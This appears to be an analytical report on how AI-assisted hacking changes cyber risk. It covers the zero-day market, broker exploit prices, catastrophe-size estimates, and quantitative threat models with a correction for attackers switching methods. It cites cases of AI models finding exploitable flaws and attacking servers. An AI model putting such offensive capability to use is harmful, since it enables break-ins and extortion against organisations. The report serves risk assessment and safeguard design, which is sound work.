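Spyware vendors sell tools for breaking into phones and computers, and a Google engineer told The Record that most of them sell mainly to states. Governments therefore probably account for most of the 42. In 2025, for the first time, Google attributed more zero-days to vendors than to state espionage groups. Charrier and colleagues take this as a sign that more customers can now get zero-days. Some of that use is expansion, because a government that can't write exploits previously had no way into an updated phone, though it may have had cruder ways to watch the same person.

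Business products accounted for 43 of the 90 zero-days (48%), the highest share yet. Fourteen were in edge devices, the equipment between an organisation's network and the internet. Investigators probably miss some attacks on these devices.

The number of zero-days is a poor guide to the number of victims. Breaking into a phone can take three or more flaws, so the vendors' 18 zero-days may represent far fewer complete attacks. But the criminals who attacked Oracle's business software used only one or two zero-days, then sent extortion emails to hundreds of organisations.

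Spies who can get zero-days don't always use them. Google names the Chinese group UNC5221 as a heavy user of zero-days, but TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* reports that the group also attacked a flaw in Ivanti's VPN devices about a month after the fix came out. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 relied on freely available tools. If zero-days became cheaper, some would therefore replace known flaws in espionage too. Cheaper zero-days would add the most harm against targets that fix known flaws quickly.

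### What do exploits cost?

TrendAI, a security company, collected the prices that brokers offer researchers for secret exploits. The table shows some of the prices offered by Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates that sells to institutions.

| What the exploit does | Price offered |
|---|---|
| Takes over an iPhone without any action by the owner | $5–7 million |
| Takes over an Android phone without any action by the owner | $5 million |
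| Takes over a phone through the Chrome browser after one click | $2–3 million |
| Takes over a Windows computer without any action by the user | $1 million |
| Runs commands on a website that uses WordPress | $500,000 |
| Runs commands on a SharePoint or SAP server | $250,000 |
| Runs commands on a Cisco or Fortinet network device | $100,000 |
| Runs commands on a common home router | $50,000 |

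Brokers' advertised prices are offers, and a seller may get less or nothing. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) ranks these price lists well below court records and well-sourced journalism as evidence of a sale. SecurityWeek reported that the broker Operation Zero once advertised $20 million for phone exploits, but the offer doesn't establish that anyone paid that much. There is better evidence that the firm Azimuth received $900,000 for opening the iPhone of a gunman in San Bernardino.

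The most expensive exploits are probably the hardest to make. Phones have so many layers of protection that an attacker needs a chain of several exploits, while Google found basic mistakes in security and networking devices, such as failing to check what a user types in. TrendAI considers edge-device exploits underpriced for the access they give, but prices also reflect how easily other people can find a similar flaw, so a low price doesn't mean that an exploit can do little damage.

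Price alone can't explain why criminals used so few zero-days. If a group paid $100,000 for a firewall exploit and used it on 300 organisations, it would spend about $333 on each, less than the $2,000 price of a stolen password in the 1,000-firm example. Finding a seller they could trust may have been a bigger obstacle than price, and few groups have the staff to extort 300 organisations. AI that finds flaws could remove the need for a seller, but it wouldn't by itself provide the staff to carry out the extortion.

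Criminals trade exploits among themselves. *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* (Antipov, 2026) describes a study by the security firm BI.ZONE of adverts on criminal forums from January to October 2026. Microsoft products accounted for 32% of the offers, WordPress for 15% and Fortinet for 7%. Sellers closed some deals in under six hours. About 77% of the flaws on offer never received a public description, according to CNews' *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (2026). Either criminals kept many real flaws secret or some sellers were lying; the researchers offered no independent proof that the exploits worked.

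About 27% of these offers were for exploits that give intruders more privileges on a computer they have already entered. Because these exploits help criminals who have logged in with stolen passwords, cheaper ones make password attacks more profitable. Attackers can also use exploits to steal passwords. Kutscher describes spies who took over network equipment and used its built-in functions to copy passwords passing through it. A diversion ratio that counts only substitution between the two methods would miss both effects.

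### What would a cheaper supply do to prices?

*The falling cost of a hack*, by the security company Xint, reports a test of whether publicly available AI models could find a critical flaw in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. The flaw was too new to be in their training data. No model found it in May 2026, but one did in July for $43, and one did in September for about $4. The test covered only the search for one flaw that Xint already knew was there, so it doesn't show that a $2 million exploit chain now costs $4.

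Pesoli and colleagues expect the market to split. They say an exploit's price depends on its usefulness to the buyer, scarcity, secrecy, legal risk and the available alternatives. AI makes unproven findings plentiful, so their price should fall. A dependable, secret exploit chain against a well-defended phone could keep its price, or become more expensive if the phone's maker uses AI to remove the easier flaws.

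Exploits may also stop working sooner. In *Introducing the Half-Day*, d'Antoine (2026) uses "half-day" for a zero-day in software that AI models search heavily. The software's maker doesn't know about the flaw, but somebody else is likely to find it soon. She expects more duplicates and more risk for buyers, who usually can't inspect an exploit before they pay. In *What Is a Bug Worth?*, Ellis (2026) defines an exploit's value as what a particular buyer expects to gain from lasting access, minus costs that include the exploit's loss of value over time.

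Long-term secret access could therefore become more expensive even as the price of an exploit falls. If a $5 million exploit lasts 20 months, secret access costs $250,000 a month. If the price falls to $2 million but the exploit lasts only five months, access costs $400,000 a month. A spy who wants to watch somebody for years is worse off, while a criminal who needs the exploit for one weekend saves $3 million. Owners of short-lived exploits also have less reason to save them for a few careful attacks, and may use them on as many targets as possible before a fix arrives.

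Zero-day use did not surge in the first eight months of 2026. Google counted 141 flaws that attackers exploited between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (Greig, 2026). Google attributes the increase to attackers quickly using high-risk flaws rather than to "a flood of new zero-days". After an AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust software, for example, one group of attackers used it within four days of disclosure and five more did within a week.

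Criminals have begun to try, however. The AI-written zero-day exploit that Google reported in May bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool, and the criminals planned to use it on a large scale, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Their own errors probably spoiled the plan, and the vendor then fixed the flaw. This matters because firms use two-factor authentication to stop attackers from logging in with stolen passwords.

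### Why is a flaw in shared software different?

Suppose that each of 1,000 firms has a 1% chance a year of a break-in that costs $1 million, and that the break-ins are unrelated. Together, the firms lose $10 million a year on average. In 99 years out of 100, between 3 and 18 of them suffer a break-in, so an insurer can plan for the losses.

Now suppose that all 1,000 firms use the same program, and that each year there is a 1% chance that attackers exploit a flaw in it everywhere at once. The average loss is still $10 million a year, but it now comes from a $1 billion loss about once every 100 years. An insurer looking at five years of claims would have a 95% chance of seeing no losses. If AI doubled the yearly risk to 2%, that chance would still be 90%.

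Attackers can already target widely used software very quickly. In October 2026, two critical flaws leaked in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article from the investment firm a16z, reports that attack attempts reached Amazon's decoy servers 12 hours before the fix came out. Attempts against decoys don't measure damage. But with a flaw like this, even firms that install every fix immediately can be too late.

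An exploit can also spread beyond its original buyer, as EternalBlue did before it was used in WannaCry and NotPetya. Parts of Coruna, a kit for attacking iPhones, came from a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris that sells exploits to the US government and its allies, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in a reader comment on Schneier (2026), *DarkSword Malware*. If AI leads governments to buy or build more exploits, more could leak.

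### How large could a single event be?

Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, tried to estimate how often very large events happen. Insurers call an event that causes many linked losses a catastrophe, or "cat". The dataset they started from had only 24 in 30 years, too few to study directly, so the researchers added smaller events with at least two victims, the "kittens", and assumed that both kinds follow the same pattern.

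The researchers used an AI model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 into unrelated incidents and linked ones. The model found more than 150 events connected to over 5,000 claims. The researchers checked 300 of the linked claims by hand and found four with the wrong label. They measured each event by its number of victims, adjusted for the number of claims that year, because insurance payments leave out part of the loss.

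They then tested whether the sizes follow a power law, a pattern that also describes earthquakes. The chance of an event of at least size x falls in proportion to

x^−(α − 1)

The best fit was α = 1.74, which makes events about 5.5 times (10^0.74) rarer with each tenfold rise in size. The paper gives a range of 5 to 7 times. To check the fit, the researchers generated artificial data from the fitted law. These data fitted the law worse than the real data did 52% of the time, well above the 10% the researchers required to call a power law plausible.

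The table gives the paper's estimates of the average worldwide wait for an event of each size. MOVEit, a file-transfer program that criminals attacked through a zero-day in 2023, was the largest event by number of victims. The loss column uses the paper's deliberately high figure of $2 billion for MOVEit, and the last column divides the loss by the average wait.

| Size compared with MOVEit | Loss | Average wait | Standard deviation | Loss per year of waiting |
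|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | $2 billion | 4.2 years | 2.9 years | $0.5 billion |
| 10 times | $20 billion | 28 years | 40 years | $0.7 billion |
| 100 times | $200 billion | 206 years | 621 years | $1.0 billion |
| 1,000 times | $2 trillion | 906 years | 4,486 years | $2.2 billion |

Losses grow tenfold from row to row, but the wait between events grows by less than that, so the rarest events contribute the most to long-run losses. When α is below 2, a power law with no upper limit has no finite average. Coalition's average claim of $116,000 is useful for pricing ordinary break-ins, but it is almost no help in estimating the risk from these rare events.

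The 206-year figure is very uncertain. Its standard deviation is three times the estimate, because the researchers used five years of claims to predict events centuries apart. The figure is also an average over 10,000 repetitions of the calculation, and a few very long waits probably raise it. Multiplying the 4.2-year wait by 5.5 twice gives a lower figure, about 127 years.

The estimate also depends on the choice of curve. Two alternatives, in which very large events become rare more quickly, fitted slightly better, but the three can't be distinguished with the available data. Henderson and colleagues kept the power law because they wanted a worst case. Even so, it may underestimate how often very large losses occur. If MOVEit's losses are put at $1 billion, nine events since 1998 were at least ten times as large, while the model expects about one in that time. The researchers reply that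 82% of the losses in that record fell between 1998 and 2004, when self-spreading worms caused much of the damage. That is a good reason to doubt that the old rate still applies, but it also shows that the rate can change a lot.

### What could a jump in AI ability change?

AI could increase the number of events of every size, make large events more common relative to small ones, or raise the size of the largest possible event. The table shows the average wait in years under hypothetical changes to the best-fit power law.

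| Change | Same size as MOVEit | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 23 | 127 |
| Twice as many events of every size | 2.1 | 12 | 64 |
| Each tenfold rise in size makes events 4 times rarer instead of 5.5 | 4.2 | 17 | 67 |
| Events stop growing at 50 times MOVEit | 4.2 | 23 | Never |

A doubled rate would be fairly easy to notice, because small events would rise from the roughly 30 a year the study found to about 60. The third row makes the largest events almost as frequent as the second row does, but doesn't make MOVEit-sized events more frequent. A decade is too short to tell a 17-year wait from a 23-year wait. A change in the upper limit would go unnoticed until an event exceeded the old limit.

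AI could plausibly affect all three. More attackers with working exploits would raise the rate. Agents that break into hundreds of organisations at once could turn small events into large ones. The upper limit depends on how many organisations share a product, how many products an attacker can exploit together and how quickly victims recover. AI could help attackers or defenders with the last two.

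Past data can't show which change is happening because the claims end in 2024, before the jump in hacking ability, and have very different causes. Of the four largest losses in the study, only MOVEit clearly began with an exploit. The attack on Change Healthcare began with a stolen password, and the CrowdStrike failure came from a faulty software update, with no attacker involved.

### Why might very large attacks stay rare?

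Worms seem to be a poor way to make money. WannaCry earned its makers very little compared with the damage it did. A worm infects more victims than a criminal group can bargain with, attracts the police, and prompts people to install the fix. This argument rests on a handful of cases, but it fits Herley's view that getting paid is often the hard part of cybercrime.

It doesn't cover all large attacks, though. The criminals behind the Oracle campaign reached many companies without a worm and could choose when to start demanding money. And a lack of profit doesn't deter a state that wants to cause damage, as Russia did with NotPetya.

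Large attacks can also prompt reactions that limit the damage. As news of NotPetya spread, companies it had not yet reached switched off their computers, and Henderson and colleagues think such reactions make their worst case too pessimistic. But reacting takes time, and the AI agents that attacked PaperCut servers needed only seconds for their first break-ins.

Defenders have the same tools as attackers and, in Project Glasswing, had the strongest ones first. Sustained work can make browsers harder to exploit. They accounted for less than 10% of zero-days in 2025, a marked fall from 2021 and 2022, although Google thinks that attackers have also become better at hiding. Pesoli and colleagues report that Mozilla found Claude Mythos Preview kept trying one route past Firefox's protections that an earlier design change had blocked. A change like that can stop a whole type of attack, however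 many individual flaws a model finds.

This advantage is greatest where one company writes the software and can update it automatically, as with browsers and many phones. It is weakest for firewalls and VPN devices, whose owners often install fixes late. Brokers also pay far less for exploits against these devices than against phones. If cheaper exploits lead to a very large loss, it is therefore more likely to start with a widely used firewall or VPN device than with an iPhone.

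## How should a threat model allow for substitution?

A threat model describes who might attack, how, and what harm would follow. AI companies use threat models to decide which abilities need extra safeguards, usually before anyone can observe losses. The two most detailed public models of AI-assisted hacking estimate each kind of attack separately, so both count a gang that switches from passwords to exploits as new harm. The formula for correcting this is simple, but it needs a diversion ratio that nobody has yet measured well.

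### From test scores to expected harm

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a six-step method for turning AI test results into an estimate of yearly losses. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies it to hacking. Both papers come from the research organisation SaferAI, and the central calculation is

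expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

The first step is to choose scenarios, each with a specific attacker, target and method. The SaferAI team chose nine, taking its attacker levels from a RAND scale that runs from hobbyists to the top units of the strongest states.

| Attacker and goal | How the attack works | Expected harm with late-2025 AI |
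|---|---|---|
| Amateur redirecting invoices | Deceptive email | Rises most |
| Small group stealing data | Bought passwords | Rises |
| Small group selling access | Phishing and password-stealing malware | Rises |
| Gang knocking services offline | Flood of traffic | Rises |
| Gang extorting small firms | Exploit, then ransomware | Rises |
| Gang extorting large firms | Exploit, then ransomware | Falls |
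| State-level group sabotaging a regional power supplier | Zero-day in remote access equipment | Rises |
| State-level group sabotaging a major power supplier | Zero-day in remote access equipment | Rises |
| Top state unit spying on a weapons maker | Malware that keeps changing its own code | Falls |

The next two steps break each scenario into parts and estimate the harm without AI. For ransomware against small firms, the team assumed ten gangs, each making 200 attempts a year. An attempt has nine stages that can fail, including entry (60% likely to work), running malicious code (50%) and encrypting the files (80%), and all nine succeed about 6.4% of the time. Each successful attack costs the victim roughly $0.8 million, mostly for recovery, so the yearly total is about $102 million.

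The fourth step is to choose AI tests that provide evidence about each part. The team used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. In the fifth step, nine security experts estimated how each part would change if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. Each expert gave 50 estimates, discussed them with the others and then revised them. This took eight weeks and cost $10,000 for one scenario, so for the other eight the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five experts. The sixth step combines the estimates by drawing thousands of random values from the experts' ranges.

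On the one scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts expected a much larger increase in harm than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The simulated experts put the most likely yearly harm from small-firm ransomware at $103 million with late-2025 AI and $196 million with an AI that solves every task in both tests. The $103 million estimate has a range of $9 million to $1.75 billion. Neither estimate is comparable with the $102 million baseline, which came from multiplying single best guesses. The two falls in the table are probably not real. The simulated experts gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline, which cut off the rare high values and lowered the average.

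The team also split AI's effect into three kinds of uplift. Efficacy uplift, the rise in an attack's chance of success, appeared in seven of the nine scenarios. Volume uplift, the rise in the number of attempts, was largest for invoice fraud and data theft using bought passwords. The ransomware scenarios showed no clear sign of target uplift, the ability to attack bigger or better-defended victims. More gangs attacked small firms, but the number attacking large ones hardly changed.

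### A gang that changes scenario

Attackers in these scenarios can't switch from one scenario to another, which matters for the team's estimate of ten gangs. The team started with about 700 ransomware affiliates and narrowed them down to 32 gangs that attack small firms and both steal and encrypt their data. It then multiplied 32 by 29%, the share of attacks that begin with an exploit, to get roughly ten.

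Suppose AI makes exploits so easy that all 32 gangs use them. The scenario's yearly harm rises from $102 million to about $328 million. But the same 32 gangs are making the same number of attacks, so if their other methods worked equally well, victims lose no more than before. An expert who foresees the switch should raise the number of gangs in this scenario, and the calculation then counts each gang that switched as an additional attacker.

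The method could allow for substitution, because it includes a "choice" step in which an attacker picks one of several techniques. This step would suit a choice between a password and an exploit, but for ransomware the team allowed only exploits as a way in. The team kept scenarios narrow so that experts could estimate them, and acknowledges that this makes the change in total cyber risk hard to work out.

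### Ten pathways and $67.9 billion

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use the same kind of calculation to compare AI companies' safety rules. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide that cost among five tiers of attacker with two pathways each, then estimate how much a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add if anyone could buy access to it.

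| Attacker tier | Pathways | Yearly harm without AI | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least skilled) | Phishing; common malware | $120bn | $26.4bn |
| 2 | Email fraud; ransomware against small firms | $140bn | $23.3bn |
| 3 | Ransomware against large firms; data theft | $150bn | $18.0bn |
| 4 | Zero-day attacks; compromised suppliers | $60bn | $0.2bn |
| 5 (states) | Disrupting infrastructure; national-scale break-ins | $30bn | $0.01bn |
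| Total | | $500bn | $67.9bn |

For ransomware against large firms, Anterola and colleagues assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI, of which half succeed and cost $4 million each. They assume AI adds 5,000 attempts, 60% of which succeed, adding $12 billion in costs. The 60% comes from Mythos Preview's record on AISI's simulated company network. When they instead multiplied the chances of each step, using the SaferAI team's figures, they got 8.4%. They don't resolve the disagreement between the two estimates, but the lower one would cut the $12 billion to about $1.7 billion.

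In this model, every AI-assisted attempt adds to the existing ones, so the diversion ratio is zero throughout. Anterola and colleagues recognise part of the problem. They note that stolen passwords can lead to ransomware, so one incident could belong to two pathways, and they recommend replacing the separate pathways with a single tree of linked ones.

The estimate of $67.9 billion in added harm also assumes that AI gives defenders no benefit. The two lowest tiers account for 73% of that total, which would fall to $43.1 billion if AI defences cancelled half of the added harm in those tiers. Zero-day attacks account for about $60 million. The total is therefore mostly an estimate of harm from phishing, fraud and ordinary malware, even though the test behind it measures how well a model takes over a network.

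Anterola and colleagues chose the pathway figures to add up to $500 billion and describe them as illustrations. They call for replacing the figures with victim surveys, breach data, ransomware records and insurance claims.

### A correction for diversion

Let s be the share of all losses that come from one path, u the multiple by which AI raises successful attacks on it, and d the diversion ratio. The extra attacks would add s × (u − 1) to total losses if they were all new. A share d of them replaces attacks on other paths, which leaves

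rise in total harm ≈ s × (u − 1) × (1 − d)

In Verizon's 2026 report, 31% of breaches began with an exploit. If AI doubles exploit attacks (u = 2) and 70% of the extra ones replace other attacks (d = 0.7), total harm rises by 0.31 × (2 − 1) × (1 − 0.7), or 9.3%. Ignoring substitution would put the increase at 31%.

But 0.31 is a share of breaches, and the formula uses a share of losses. Ransomware that began with an exploit made up about 18% of the insurer Coalition's claim costs, or 9% if Sophos's lower figure for exploits is right. Losses reported to the FBI include far more fraud, and its five "cyber threat" crimes made up 2.5% of the total, although that leaves out most ransomware costs. The table assumes that exploit attacks double.

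| Share of losses (s) | d = 0 | d = 0.3 | d = 0.7 | d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31% (breaches, for comparison) | 31% | 21.7% | 9.3% | 3.1% |
| 18% (Coalition) | 18% | 12.6% | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| 9% (Coalition, with Sophos's exploit share) | 9% | 6.3% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| 2.5% (FBI, if every such crime used an exploit) | 2.5% | 1.8% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Measuring harm by losses instead of breaches matters about as much as allowing for substitution. A large u can also outweigh a small d. At d = 0.7, exploit attacks would have to rise to 4.3 times their old level to do as much harm as a doubling with no substitution.

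The formula assumes attacks on both paths cost victims the same amount. If they don't, (1 − d) becomes (1 − d × k), where k is the average loss from a replaced attack divided by the average loss from an exploit attack. Suppose criminals switch from hijacking email accounts, which costs victims $27,000 a claim, to ransomware, which costs $262,000. Then k is about 0.1, and with s at 18% and d at 0.7 the rise is 16.7%. That is close to the 18% without substitution because the replaced attacks cost victims much less.

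Anterola and colleagues give a formula for a different kind of substitution, in which one attacker tries two ways into the same firm:

chance of entry = 1 − (1 − chance by phishing) × (1 − chance by exploit)

If phishing works 40% of the time and an exploit 20%, an attacker who tries both gets in 52% of the time. Doubling the exploit's chance to 40% raises that to 64%, an increase of less than a quarter. The $67.9 billion figure doesn't use this formula, but a threat model could use it for each firm and the diversion ratio for the market as a whole.

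### Where the formula fails

The formula doesn't work for victims that a path has never reached. In the 1,000-firm example, nobody used new flaws at the starting price, so their share of losses was zero, and multiplying zero by any number can't give the 250 extra victims. The same problem arises in the SaferAI team's work with amateurs who have never attacked industrial sites. In these cases, a modeller has to estimate the number of new attacks directly and multiply it by the loss from each.

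Criminals also need staff to negotiate and collect payments. If exploits begin 38% of ransomware cases, as at Coalition, then doubling those cases without any diversion means handling 38% more victims. Gangs that can't handle that many will drop other victims, which pushes d towards 1. Staffing may limit gangs less than this suggests, since Beazley Security's ransomware cases rose by 38% in a single quarter of 2026.

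AI changes the other paths too. Email and payment fraud makes up about 40% of Coalition's costs. If AI also raised successful fraud of this kind by half, and a fifth of the extra fraud replaced other crime (both figures are invented), total losses would rise by 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 16%. That is about three times the 5.4% from exploits. The model also needs a term for better tools for moving through a network. If they made 20% more ransomware break-ins succeed, total losses would rise by about 9%, however the intruders got in.

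A threat model needs a separate term for rare, very large events, equal to the extra yearly chance of an event multiplied by its cost. Henderson and colleagues' power-law estimates imply that doubling the rate of $20 billion events would add about $0.7 billion a year to average losses. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* warns that experts find such extremes hard to judge, and suggests modelling them separately. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* does this with a model of destructive worms like WannaCry and NotPetya.

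Finally, u and d change as people react. In the comments on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, the SaferAI team's summary of its work, a reader objected that attacks multiply when they prove profitable and that defenders spend more when losses mount. He thought experts should estimate total damage directly. The team agreed that assuming unchanging defences and independent factors was a weakness, but replied that experts who answer one broad question may each have a different scenario in mind. It would like to try both approaches and compare them. A modeller who uses the correction could at least recalculate it each year with new values of u and d.

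### Estimating the diversion ratio

Existing evidence gives only rough values for d.

| Evidence | Diversion ratio | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Beazley Security's ransomware cases, spring to summer 2026 | Below 0.1 | AI may have increased password attacks too, hiding a switch |
| Bug hunters who moved away from Glasswing firms' code | About 0.67 | They are researchers, not criminals |
| British businesses without a two-week patching policy that also don't ask for a second proof of identity | Up to about 0.6 | Assumes that the two precautions are unrelated |
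| Ransomware victims with a leaked password in the past year | Up to 0.73 | Many leaked passwords no longer work |

The last two rows measure overlap. If gangs have staff to spare, a new exploit attack replaces another attack only where the firm had a second affordable way in, so d can't be higher than the overlap. The 0.7 in the worked example is therefore near the highest value that overlap alone could produce. A higher value would require gangs to be short of staff.

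Insurers could estimate d better by comparing exposed and unexposed policyholders, as described earlier, and one large insurer has enough claims for a rough answer. Coalition's figures imply about 320 ransomware claims a year per 100,000 policies, of which about 120 begin with an exploit. If exploit claims doubled, chance variation alone would leave an estimate of d uncertain by roughly 0.35 in either direction. That estimate could distinguish a d of 0.7 from 0.1, but not from 0.5. Several insurers would have to pool their claims to make it more precise.

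Breach reports usually give only the route the attacker used. For every break-in that began with an exploit, investigators could also record whether the firm had a leaked password that still worked or a login without multi-factor authentication.

### Yearly checks

The SaferAI team has checked its baseline against real payments. Its estimate, scaled up to the number of people it believes work in ransomware, implies about $600 million a year in ransoms, not far below the roughly $800 million victims paid worldwide in 2024. The team had not tested its predicted effect of AI against incident data when it published its summary.

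Murray and colleagues propose that if a threat model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly figures show no effect, its makers should review it. Most predictions are too small for this test, because ordinary changes in crime can easily hide an effect of that size. Anterola and colleagues predict $67.9 billion in extra harm, a 14% rise on their baseline, but losses reported to the FBI rose 26% in 2025, before the strongest models existed. Their model also implies about 18% more harm from email fraud, but Travelers' email compromise claims rose 57% in the first half of 2026, when Mythos Preview was still restricted to selected organisations.

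Claims per policy, broken down by how the attacker got in, are a better test. The next table starts with 100 ransomware claims, 38 of which began with an exploit, and doubles the exploit claims.

| Diversion ratio | Exploit claims | Other claims | Total | Exploit share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76 | 62 | 138 | 55% |
| 0.3 | 76 | 51 | 127 | 60% |
| 0.7 | 76 | 35 | 111 | 68% |
| 1 | 76 | 24 | 100 | 76% |

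The share of attacks that begin with an exploit rises most when attackers only switch methods and there are no extra victims, so a rise in that share can't confirm a threat model's estimate of harm.

Modellers should write down their values of u and d before the year's data arrive. If exploit claims stay flat while AI scores keep rising, u is too high. If exploit claims double and other claims don't fall relative to the trend at similar firms without exposed software, d is too high. If both kinds of claims move as predicted but reverse within a year, defenders have probably adapted, and the model needs to include that adaptation.

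Losses take time to appear, so it helps to track earlier signs. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* suggests monitoring AI-generated code in malware samples, criminals' discussions of AI tools and changes in the labour fraud operations use. These would show that criminals are adopting AI, which is necessary for the predicted harm but doesn't prove that the harm is occurring.

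### Setting capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI company commits itself to extra safeguards. Anterola and colleagues compared the three main companies' cyber thresholds in July 2026. OpenAI's "High" level covers models that remove bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, whether or not total harm rises. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to expected harm beyond what would occur without generative AI, so it depends on how far AI-enabled attacks replace other attacks. Anthropic had no cyber threshold.

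Allowing for substitution rarely changes whether public access to a strong model looks dangerous. At d = 0.7, the $67.9 billion falls to $20.4 billion, still far above the $1 billion that Anterola and colleagues use as a reference point. Substitution alone would bring it below $1 billion only if d exceeded 0.985. But if we take the lowest estimate of cybercrime's total cost and assume that AI defences cancel all the added harm in the two lowest tiers, $3.7 billion remains, and d = 0.73 would be enough. The $1 billion reference is imperfect because it comes from a California law about single incidents, while most of the $67.9 billion comes from many small ones.

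Substitution has more effect on how strict safeguards need to be. Anterola and colleagues calculate that a company would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what open sale would allow to stay below $1 billion. At d = 0.7, the limit would be 4.9%. Both limits are hard to meet, and nobody has shown that an existing safeguard meets either.

How much substitution matters also depends on the test. Anterola and colleagues propose that extra safeguards should begin when a model can complete AISI's simulated network attack even once within a fixed computing budget and number of trials. That attack starts after entry, so attackers switching from passwords to exploits would hardly affect what the result means. The switch would matter much more for a test of exploit writing.

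The case for caution is that the correction may understate the risk. Espionage hardly appears in the loss shares, and the diversion ratio is near zero for a ministry that has closed every easy way in. Doubling is also a modest assumption given how fast test scores have risen. A company can't recall an open-weight model, so waiting for a good estimate of d could mean acting too late.

Overstating the risk also does harm. Safeguards that keep criminals out can slow the people who fix flaws, and a threat model that sets defenders' benefit to zero leaves out that loss. Predictions of large harm that never arrives would make later warnings easier to dismiss. They could also shift spending towards stopping exploits, even though phishing, fraud and stolen passwords cause most of the losses insurers record.

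Companies can allow for both concerns by using the capability test and the harm estimate for different decisions. The capability test should decide when extra scrutiny begins, because companies can run it before loss data is available. The harm estimate, with d varied from about 0.1 to 0.7, should inform how tightly to restrict access and which defences to fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls for regular updates to threat models as the balance between attackers and defenders changes in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Insurers' yearly claims data would be a good reason for an update.
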